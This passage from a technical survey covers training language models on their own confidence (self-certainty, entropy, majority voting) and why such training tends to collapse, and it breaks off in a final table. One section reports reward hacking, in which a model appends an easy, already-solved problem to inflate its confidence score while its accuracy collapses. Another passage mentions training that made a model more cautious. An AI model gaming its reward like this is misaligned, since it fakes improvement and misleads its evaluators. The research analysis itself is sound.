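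### How Intuitor works

Intuitor uses GRPO, but replaces the check of the answer with self-certainty. In the main experiment, the model wrote seven responses to each of 128 problems before every update. The program calculated the self-certainty u of each response and used it to work out the response's advantage, A:

A = (u − group mean) / group standard deviation

Kang and colleagues published self-certainty scores for six responses to a word problem. In the problem, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that, so the correct answer for 16 glasses is $64. The six scores have a mean of 16.44 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The last two columns show the advantages if the reward were instead 1 for matching the most common answer, or 1 for matching an answer key.

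| Answer | Self-certainty | Advantage, Intuitor | Advantage, most common answer | Advantage, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 17.13 | 1.54 | −1.00 | −0.71 |
| $64 (right) | 16.94 | 1.12 | −1.00 | 1.41 |
| $64 (right) | 16.36 | −0.18 | −1.00 | 1.41 |
| $50 | 16.21 | −0.51 | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| $50 | 16.13 | −0.69 | 1.00 | −0.71 |
| $50 | 15.87 | −1.27 | 1.00 | −0.71 |

Intuitor would most strongly reinforce a wrong response, which misread the prices as a geometric series, and would discourage one of the right ones. But the two right responses have a higher average advantage (0.47) than the four wrong ones (−0.23), and rewarding the most common answer would have reinforced only mistakes. Kang and colleagues chose this problem because both simple methods of picking an answer fail on it, so it is not typical. Training on confidence rewards can still work despite many such errors if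 right responses tend to score higher across thousands of problems.

The program then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of all the responses:

min( c × A, clip(c) × A ) − β × KL

Here c is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, and clip(c) limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token in a response with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, raising that probability above 0.6 brings no further gain in that update. The KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and β is its weight.

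Training on self-certainty favours tokens that lead to confident predictions later, and does not directly reward the model for picking its most probable token. All seven responses follow the same prompt, so the model's first next-token distribution is the same for each and adds nothing to the comparison. If every response were a single token, all the scores would be equal and the model would learn nothing. Longer responses get different scores because each token changes the predictions that come after it. The favoured tokens might form a clear plan or a careful intermediate step, but also a phrase that starts a predictable routine.

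### Results on mathematics and programming

Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on about 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, in 58 updates. The table gives the share of test questions the model answered correctly after training. MATH500 contains 500 problems, also from MATH. In CRUXEval-O the model predicts the output of short Python programs, and in LiveCodeBench it writes programs.

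| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.673 | 0.544 | 0.093 | 0.236 |
| GRPO with known answers | 0.826 | 0.636 | 0.085 | 0.341 |
| GRPO with the most common answer as the key | 0.820 | 0.636 | 0.086 | 0.299 |
| Intuitor | 0.792 | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.416 |

On the two mathematics tests, Intuitor achieved about three quarters of the gain from training with known answers. It did better than that training on both programming tests, although the model had trained only on mathematics. In a control run, rewarding each response with 0 or 1 at random made the model much worse, so the training process alone does not explain the improvement.

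Most of Intuitor's gain in mathematics came early. After 10 updates, the Intuitor model scored 0.811 on GSM8K and 0.618 on MATH500, slightly above its final scores. The model trained on known answers scored 0.758 and 0.596 at that point and kept improving. This suggests that Intuitor quickly brought out abilities the model already had and added little after that.

Some of those abilities were as basic as replying in the right format. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.002 on GSM8K before training, because it often produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt. After training with Intuitor, it scored 0.711. It is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from a few dozen updates that used no information about whether its answers were right.

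The programming results may have a similar explanation. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the 3B model returned the blank template unchanged through update 20, wrote an incorrect program at update 30 and a correct one at update 40. After training, it often described its approach in words before writing the code, while the model trained on known answers tended to write code immediately. Zhao and colleagues suggest that describing the approach first makes the later text easier for the model to predict, which raises self-certainty. The same model trained on programming problems instead of mathematics also scored 0.153 on LiveCodeBench.

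A change of format or approach would also explain why the scores rose under greedy decoding, which Zhao and colleagues used for all their tests. If training had only sharpened each prediction, without changing how the tokens ranked, the greedy answers would have stayed the same.

The advantage in programming depended on the penalty weight β, so it is less secure than it appears in the table. The LiveCodeBench score was 0.153 with a weight of 0.005, 0.130 with 0.01, 0.090 with 0.0001, and 0.081 without a penalty. The last two are below the base model's 0.093. Zhao and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for training with known answers. They give the weight in the main experiment as 0.005 in the text but 0.0005 in their list of settings.

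The advantage in writing programs also disappeared in larger models. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.190 with Intuitor and 0.200 with known answers, and the 14B version scored 0.300 with Intuitor and 0.296 with known answers. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, however, the two methods tied for the 7B model (0.750), and Intuitor was slightly ahead for the 14B model (0.770 against 0.758). Intuitor also worked on two models from other families. For OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 0.302 to 0.372, compared with 0.374 for training with known answers. This makes it less likely that the gains come only from Qwen models having seen the test questions.

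Training with Intuitor also made self-certainty better at separating right from wrong answers. On MATH500, right and wrong answers differed more clearly in self-certainty after Intuitor than after training with known answers, even though self-certainty was higher overall. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how well self-certainty was calibrated.

### Log-probability as the reward

Zhao and colleagues also tried two rewards closely related to perplexity, the summed log-probability of the response and the average log-probability per token. Maximizing the average is the same as minimizing perplexity. With the sum, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became very short and its accuracy fell sharply. With the average, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to write overly long responses and its performance got worse.

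Rewarding total log-probability can favour a short guess over a correct solution. A correct 100-token solution with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a total of −30, while a five-token guess averaging −1.0 has a total of −5. Rewarding the average instead can favour repetitive text. If the model adds 300 repetitive tokens averaging −0.02 to the same solution, the average for the whole response rises to −0.09 and its perplexity falls from 1.35 to 1.09, so the reward is much higher even though the solution is no better.

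But these experiments are limited. The 1.5B model already produced a lot of repetitive text before training, so a stronger model might have taken longer to degrade under the second reward. Zhao and colleagues also reused the settings from their main experiment without tuning them for log-probability.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same summed log-probability as a reward and got large gains. They trained one 7B model on 35,000 mathematics problems and another on 25,000 programming problems, with four responses to each problem. They used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline from each response's reward: the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. They also tested negative entropy as a reward. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests and two programming tests.

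| Reward | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Known answers, RLOO | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| Known answers, GRPO | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Agreement with the model's other answers | 40.7% | not applicable |
| Summed log-probability | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Negative summed entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% |

Early stopping is one likely reason for the different outcome. Agarwal and colleagues used performance on a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. If training on log-probability helps at first and does harm later, this would keep the gains and avoid the collapse. The method would then still depend partly on known answers, since measuring performance on mathematics and programming normally requires them. Their study also used larger models and a different baseline, so the two papers do not establish which difference mattered most.

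### Low entropy as the reward

The negative entropy reward adds up the entropy of every next-token distribution in the response:

reward = −Σ H

Negative entropy has the same expected value as the summed log-probability when the model samples from its own probabilities, by the entropy identity, but the two rewards favor different responses. A response scores higher on log-probability when its tokens are more probable, and higher on negative entropy when the model had fewer plausible options for each token, whichever one it picked. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that log-probability suits shorter problems where a few different approaches are reasonable, and that negative entropy suits long chains of reasoning that might go off track.

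*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) points out that the summed version penalizes length as well as uncertainty, because entropy is never negative. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the length penalty. The paper also describes a reward based on squared probabilities. This reward favours certainty too, but it encourages longer responses because every token adds a positive amount.

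RENT also uses negative entropy as its only reward, and it improved Qwen and Mistral models on mathematics and science questions. Lower entropy near the end of a response, especially in the final answer, correlated most strongly with better accuracy, while entropy in the early tokens had little relation to it. This result concerns how entropy and accuracy change together as a model trains. Zollo and colleagues instead compared the responses of finished models, which may explain why they found the probability of the final answer to be a worse guide to correctness than that of the whole response.

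Zhao and colleagues had much less success with an averaged negative entropy reward. (Their printed formula would reward high entropy, but the reversed sign appears to be a typing error.) After a few updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B reached about the same peak accuracy as with Intuitor, but its accuracy then declined steadily over two passes through the data, while the Intuitor version stayed near its peak.

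Even with early stopping, rewarding low entropy is not useful for every model. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 19.6% on the five mathematics tests before training, 19.9% after training on negative entropy and 20.5% after training on log-probability. Training with known answers raised its average to 25.6%, so the model was capable of improving. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's confidence was a less reliable guide than Qwen's because Llama initially lacked some of Qwen's reasoning habits.

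They also tried the task of predicting whether a particular person would agree with a statement, given other things that person believes. Accuracy was 65.9% before training and no more than 66.3% after. A model's confidence about what people generally think may not help much in predicting what one individual thinks.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to semantic entropy, which treats different wordings of the same answer as one answer. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reduce its semantic entropy on unlabelled questions raised its accuracy on mathematics tests from 33.7% to 51.6%. This method doesn't penalize the model for varying its phrasing, so it creates less incentive for repetitive text.

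### Training on a single problem

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, used no reinforcement learning. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write responses to one problem and adjusted the model to reduce the average entropy of its predictions directly:

loss = (1/N) × Σ H

This narrows each distribution whether or not the response is useful. After 10 updates, average accuracy on six tests of mathematics, logic and programming had risen from 29.2% to 51.1%. That matched the best of the comparison models, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, in most cases on thousands of problems.

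A single problem cannot have taught the model much mathematics. Gao and colleagues describe the method as shaping the model's distribution rather than as learning. It raises the probability of tokens that are already likely and lowers the probability of unlikely ones. The trained model worked best at low temperatures, which fits this description.

A developer who trains one model this way should expect less than the published figure. After the tenth update, the loss kept falling but mathematics performance began to decline. Changing the random seed could change the average mathematics score by up to a factor of two. Gao and colleagues preferred a training temperature of 0.5 because the results varied more and so reached a higher peak, although higher temperatures gave better results on average.

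Gao and colleagues also needed known answers to choose the problem, because they looked for problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. If the model succeeds with probability q, the variance of its success is q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5. Their example concerns wind pressure on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind's speed. Its recorded answer is 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct one is about 12.7. The entropy loss does not use the recorded answer, so the error did not affect the loss directly, but it may have affected how often the model was marked right.

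As with the other methods, the benefit depended on the starting model. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 29.6% to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23.6% to 24.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell from 44.1% to 39.1% for a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

Qwen's gains may have been large because it had seen the test problems during pretraining. To rule this out, a later version of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* pretrained a 7B model from scratch on data that excluded the test material, and still reports substantial gains. Memorized test questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

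### Turning confidence into preferences

The methods above score whole responses. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, score only the final answer, and use the scores to rank responses. For each question, they take the ten most probable first tokens and continue each one by greedy decoding, which gives ten different responses. They find the part of each response that contains the answer and calculate its confidence:

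confidence = (1/M) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

M is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities at each token. If the top two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, that token contributes the difference, 0.65.

The ranked responses then replace human preferences. In one version, the researchers train a reward model to predict the rankings and use it for reinforcement learning with an established procedure called PPO. In the other, they train the language model directly on the ranked pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The table compares both versions with the original models. CommonsenseQA and ARC Easy are multiple-choice tests, and MultiArith consists of arithmetic word problems.

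| Model and test | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: PPO | ECE: original | ECE: PPO | ECE: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Qwen 2.5, MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
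| Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |

With PPO, calibration clearly improved on both multiple-choice tests. The changes on arithmetic were small and went in both directions, so the researchers' claim that calibration improved on every task is too strong. DPO made calibration worse in five of the six cases.

Rewarding a model for confidence can reduce its overconfidence. In one example, the model had to say what people gain by studying a new subject and wrongly chose "fatigue". Training lowered its probability for that answer from 0.993 to 0.712 and raised its probability for the right answer, "knowledge", from 0.004 to 0.138. One possible reason is that the reward model receives only the text of a response, so the model being trained cannot raise its reward just by making its probabilities more extreme, as it could if the program recalculated its confidence after each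 update. It has to write text that resembles the responses the original model was confident in, and those may contain better reasoning.

The method can also strengthen tendencies unrelated to correctness. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on a set of prompts that test for excessive caution, the model became more cautious. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the new responses to the old ones 63% of the time. The researchers describe the change as both an improvement in safety and an increase in an existing bias.

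### Exploiting the confidence score

A model can learn to raise a confidence score without improving its answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this by rewarding a model for its self-certainty, as calculated by a fixed copy of the original base model. Around update 100, the model learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

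Because self-certainty is an average over tokens, adding easy text can raise it. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average self-certainty of 15, and the model then adds 200 tokens about a familiar problem that average 20. The score for the whole response rises to 17.5, although the solution hasn't changed.

In a parallel run, the model scored itself, as it normally does in Intuitor, so the scorer changed with every update. The model did not learn the trick in the run shown, and its accuracy stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation, because the reward changes along with the model.

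Their work on larger models makes that conclusion doubtful. With the original settings, training failed almost immediately, even though the scorer was updating. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and this tendency grew during training. The smaller model had learned a very similar trick when trained with the fixed scorer. The 3B model's prompt included an instruction to stop as soon as it gave its answer, which may have helped prevent the problem.

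Zhao and colleagues got the larger models to train smoothly by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) and sampling more responses per problem. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the 7B model improved briefly and then got worse, while at 1 × 10⁻⁶ it remained stable.

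## Why confidence rewards stop working

Models trained on confidence rewards usually improve at first and then get worse, sometimes until they answer almost nothing correctly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed explanation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks with checkable answers.) They argue that confidence rewards sharpen the model, making its favoured answers even more probable, so the result depends on how often those answers were right to begin with.

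### How the reward sharpens the model

For each question, training tries to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from its current probabilities. It maximizes this quantity:

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀(y) is the current probability of response y, π(y) is its new probability, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for change. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every response, which gives:

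π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The best new policy therefore multiplies each old probability by an exponential of the reward. If the reward is the average log-probability per token, this exponential equals the response's perplexity to the power −1/β. With β = 1, training divides each response's probability by its perplexity and then rescales the results.

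He et al. apply the same analysis to majority voting, which gives a reward of 1 to responses that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves, separately, that this reward drives the probability of the model's top answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

### An example with two answers

Suppose a model answers with a single token, either A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Training rewards A, the more common answer, with β = 1. Each round starts from the previous round's model and multiplies the odds of A by e, or about 2.72.

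| Round | Perplexity of A | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.09 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 97% | 3% |

The rewards and perplexities are the same whichever answer is right. Rewarding average log-probability instead would raise the probability of A to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96.

The proof assumes that the most common answer never changes, and this assumption requires many samples. With only eight samples, B would win the first vote outright about 17% of the time. He et al. tested the assumption on four mathematics problems with 1,024 samples each. The top answer's share started between 7% and 15% and reached at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

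Penalizing distance from the original model, rather than from the previous round's model, would stop A at 0.80 in this example. But at a common penalty weight of 0.005, the exponential is e²⁰⁰, so the best policy would still be almost completely certain.

The derivation explains why confidence rises, but not why accuracy can fall below its starting level. It treats each question separately, so accuracy should settle at the level the original model would reach by always giving its most common answer. That level is usually higher than the starting accuracy. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 samples, compared with 33.2% over two samples.

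A collapse must therefore involve changes that spread from one question to others, which can happen because the same weights answer all of them. In one extreme test, He and colleagues took a single round of votes on 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates using the rewards fixed by those votes. The voting reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three separate competitions fell to zero.

### The rise and fall of accuracy

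In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority voting and once with known answers. Voting matched or beat known answers early on. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

They then varied the temperature, the penalty, the number of responses per problem and the number of updates per batch, using five different rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed. With majority voting, making 64 small updates per batch instead of one caused a collapse within 20 steps, probably because the rewards were soon based on an outdated version of the model. Using 32 responses per problem caused a collapse within 180 steps, while training with eight lasted a full pass through the data. The most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

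He et al. call collapse inevitable, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Training on self-certainty stayed stable with every number of responses they tried, though it brought little improvement. Their general argument about sharpening doesn't fully cover self-certainty either, because a response can have high self-certainty without being the most probable one.

In another experiment, the model was trained on one problem at a time and rewarded for low perplexity. Across 25 problems, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. On the other 22, training only raised the model's confidence in the answer it already gave.

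Stopping early can preserve the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy under majority voting peaked at roughly double its starting level on each of three training sets, but longer training could cause collapse. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to determine when to stop. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) instead tries to sustain the gains by comparing self-certainty across responses and using the resulting feedback selectively.

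### Confidence rewards for programming

Majority voting is hard to use for programming, because two correct programs can look completely different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore compared four rewards based on token probabilities. All four fit one formula:

reward = (1/N) × Σ g

N is the number of tokens in the response, and g is a measure of confidence at each token.

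| Reward | Value of g at each token |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Distance of the whole distribution from a uniform one |
| Negative entropy | −H |
| Log-probability | ln of the chosen token's probability |
| Probability gap | Highest probability minus the second highest |

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. With negative entropy as the reward, its LiveCodeBench score peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, while GRPO with real program tests reached 15.4% after 100. Scores under all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the score under self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200.

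In the main comparison, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. The average negative log-probability per token fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, so perplexity fell from about 2.9 to between 1.1 and 1.2. The early gain may have come partly from the 8,192-token limit on responses. With an average of 7,300 tokens, many responses probably hit the limit before the model finished its program, so slightly shorter ones would have scored better.

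Training on self-certainty also made confidence less informative about whether a program was correct. It raised the scores of right and wrong programs alike, and after 105 steps the scores distinguished right programs from wrong ones less well than they did after GRPO. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in their earlier work on mathematics, but they used a different model and a shorter training run.

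Jin and colleagues also tried confidence training as a warm-up for GRPO. After 50 steps of self-certainty training, 40 steps of GRPO gave 15.1% accuracy, about the same as GRPO from the start. After 105 steps, the same GRPO training reached only 12.0%. A short warm-up might save some of the work of writing program tests, but it did not produce a better model.

The results varied between models. The table shows the share of LiveCodeBench problems each model solved in a single attempt. The DeepSeek model was retrained with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

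| Model | GRPO with program tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% (probability gap) | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% (self-certainty) | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.1% | 17.1% (probability gap) | 15.5% |

Self-certainty clearly beat program tests on Qwen3-4B, and its lead lasted to the end of the 105-step run. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, however, the two were nearly equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. For the other two models, the confidence rewards did not reliably beat a random reward. (The random result for the 7B model comes from a test with a longer length limit.)

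### Different rewards, different failures

The type of reward influences how a model fails, but does not completely determine it.

| Reward | Failure on mathematics | Failure on programming |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | Very short answers | Not tested |
| Average log-probability or negative entropy | Repetitive text | Very short or maximum-length responses |
| Probability gap | Not tested | Very short or maximum-length responses, sometimes with heavy repetition |
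| Self-certainty | Slow decline | Very short responses |
| Majority vote | Slow decline, with confident wrong answers | Not tested |

The mathematics column mostly comes from He and colleagues. Totals favour short answers and averages can favour repetitive text, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests of log-probability.

Jin and colleagues' programming results do not fit this pattern neatly, because responses often became much shorter even though all four rewards were averages. Their appendix also reports maximum-length responses for three of the rewards, apparently with the same settings that produced short ones in the main comparison. A developer therefore can't predict from the formula alone whether responses will get longer or shorter.

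Majority voting can also reward answers that contradict the model's own reasoning. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On another question, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0 again. Every sampled response to each question ended in 0, so all of them received the full reward.

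The model gave a confident wrong answer, but it could still reason. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly reports that after majority voting collapsed on mathematics, performance on programming and general knowledge tests stayed about the same. Self-certainty and entropy rewards affected other tasks more, which the paper attributes to the model concentrating its probability on very few tokens.

### Dependence on the starting model

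He et al. measured how long different models could train on majority voting before collapsing. They tracked the share of responses whose voting reward matched the reward from an answer key. This share collapsed by step 40 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 0.8 throughout for a version of the Qwen model that had already trained on examples of reasoning.

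They propose using the step at which this share drops below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training with known answers. Across seven models, the drop came between steps 14 and 195, and models in which it came later tended to gain more. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. But seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and the claim that the test needs no known answers is wrong as stated, because checking whether the rewards match requires an answer key.

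Model size does not explain how long confidence rewards keep working. Jin and colleagues cite the success of Qwen3-4B to suggest that larger models can benefit more from these rewards, but their 7B model did badly. In mathematics experiments by He and colleagues, the rewards kept working longer for Qwen3-1.7B than for Qwen3-4B.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) emphasize initial entropy instead. They mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture on self-certainty. The base model started with an entropy of 0.81 and improved significantly, while the instruction-tuned version started at 0.38 and barely improved. He and colleagues object that base models often start with higher entropy and still collapse sooner. Both findings could be right, since a model with high entropy may improve more at first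 without training for longer before it collapses.

Raising entropy does not seem to be a reliable fix. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested two ways of encouraging higher entropy early in Qwen3-8B's training. Neither raised the accuracy at which the model levelled off, so the paper treats low entropy as a sign of the problem, not a sufficient explanation for it.

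### When small training sets are safe

Training with majority voting was much more stable on small sets of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

They suggest that the model adapts to a few specific problems without changing much overall. After 600 steps, its divergence from the original model was 0.057 when trained on 32 problems and about twice that when trained on 512. This fits their explanation but does not prove that the smaller change prevented the collapse.

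The result strengthens the case for using confidence rewards in test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. Training on the 40 problems of another competition, AMC 2023, improved accuracy on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 and did not cause a collapse.

He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was almost always wrong. The model grew more certain of those wrong answers, but its accuracy on both competitions still improved.

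Test-time training was less safe for programming. Jin and colleagues trained their 1.5B model on the 279 LiveCodeBench problems it would be tested on. Responses became much shorter around step 70, later than with the larger training set, and accuracy fell from 16% to 10% when self-certainty was the reward. This doesn't contradict the results on mathematics, which used a different model, task and reward, but it shows that training on the test questions is not enough to prevent a decline.

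### Rewards from checking the answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 is easy.

He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such puzzles with three kinds of reward: the average log-probability of the response, the model's own judgment after checking its expression, and a program's check of the expression. Self-checking gave higher accuracy than log-probability for both models. Around step 200, the 1.7B and 4B models began to exploit errors in their own checking, but the rewards then became more accurate again and performance kept improving.

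Self-checking is not fully independent, because the same model writes and judges the answer. Its success also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

The main advantage of outside checks, such as a program that checks arithmetic or runs code, is that they do not become less reliable as the model changes. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewards from a model's own signals generally cannot beat rewards for correctness, except under strong assumptions about which solutions the model can already produce.

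### What the early gains show

Researchers disagree about why accuracy rises before it falls. Some think confidence rewards draw out reasoning ability that the model already had but used unreliably. Others think the model mostly learns to put its answer in the expected format and to give its most common answer every time. A better prompt and majority voting could achieve much of that without training.

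Zhang and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence for the sceptics. They scored Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH500 separately for correctness and format.

| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After 20 steps, a test that required the right format would show a gain of 28 problems, even though the model solved two fewer. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers.) The model also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in its reasoning. Changing direction less often may have helped it finish at first, but later made it settle on an answer too soon.

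Models also learn the format from other kinds of reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), GRPO training on GSM8K raised accuracy on MATH500 by 13 percentage points under strict marking, but only 3 points when the marking ignored format.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including three on confidence rewards. Most reported scores for the starting model well below those from official or standardized tests, and some trained models scored below the starting model when it was tested properly. However, the comparison relied on published scores, and better testing might have raised the trained models' scores too.

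*Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several different rewards. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 28.8 points when the reward was based on known correct answers, 26.5 with majority voting, 24.6 when wrong answers were rewarded, and 21.4 with random rewards. So most of the gain from majority voting did not require the votes to be right. Wrong-answer and random rewards are not a general way to improve models, though. They often failed on Llama and OLMo models, and in a control experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a random reward made Qwen2.5-3B much worse.

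Random rewards may help because the training algorithm itself can sharpen a model. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO still shifted the model towards the option it had originally favoured, while a simpler algorithm did not.

The optimists' best evidence is He and colleagues' test-time training on AIME 2024. After training with majority voting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 68.1% right with single answers, while the original model got 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 samples. For a 1.5B version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. Sharpening each answer separately could not have produced these gains, so training on some problems must have helped with others.

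That help could still have come from changes in format. If the original model often failed to finish or to mark its final answer, those responses would have added nothing useful to the vote. The test also had only 30 problems, so the 7B model's 17-point lead is a difference of about five problems. Grading the original model's responses regardless of format, and giving it enough tokens to finish, would show how much of the gain remains. For Qwen3-4B's success in programming, the most useful missing control is training with a random reward.

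## Perplexity for choosing training data and refining other rewards

Perplexity can guide training without being the only reward. Developers use it to choose which examples a model trains on, to refine a reward for correct answers, and to label unlabelled data. These methods use information besides the model's confidence, such as an answer key or a rule against contradictions.

### Familiar and surprising examples

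Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher". For each token in the teacher's answer, training raises the token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gave it. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.95 for one with a probability of 0.05. Text that the student predicts poorly therefore changes it much more than text it already predicts well.

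A large change is useful only if the surprising tokens contain something worth learning. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, calculates a "perplexity premium", which is how much higher the average negative log-probability is for a teacher's correction than for the student's own text. The most surprising tokens were mostly in the teacher's explanations, which mix reasoning with style, so the student may spend much of its training learning the teacher's phrasing. The paper proposes rewriting the corrections in the student's style before training on them.

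Large changes can also damage skills the model already has. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing pretraining data into later training greatly reduced this damage, and that text the model generated itself worked just as well. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to the new material by training on solutions that a language model has written or rephrased.

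Broad evidence shows that models learn well from familiar, low-perplexity data. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that perplexity consistently predicted how effective the training was. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), student models learned most from the summaries with the lowest perplexity, which came from a Qwen model rather than GPT-5 mini or human experts. But that study compared only three sources, and the Qwen model belonged to the same model family as the students.

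The data with the lowest perplexity is not always the best for training. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five student models on each of 11 teacher models' solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The table shows six of the teachers for one student, Qwen2.5-7B, with average negative log-probabilities converted to perplexity.

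| Teacher | Perplexity under the student | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 1.73 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 1.82 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.92 | 52.0% |
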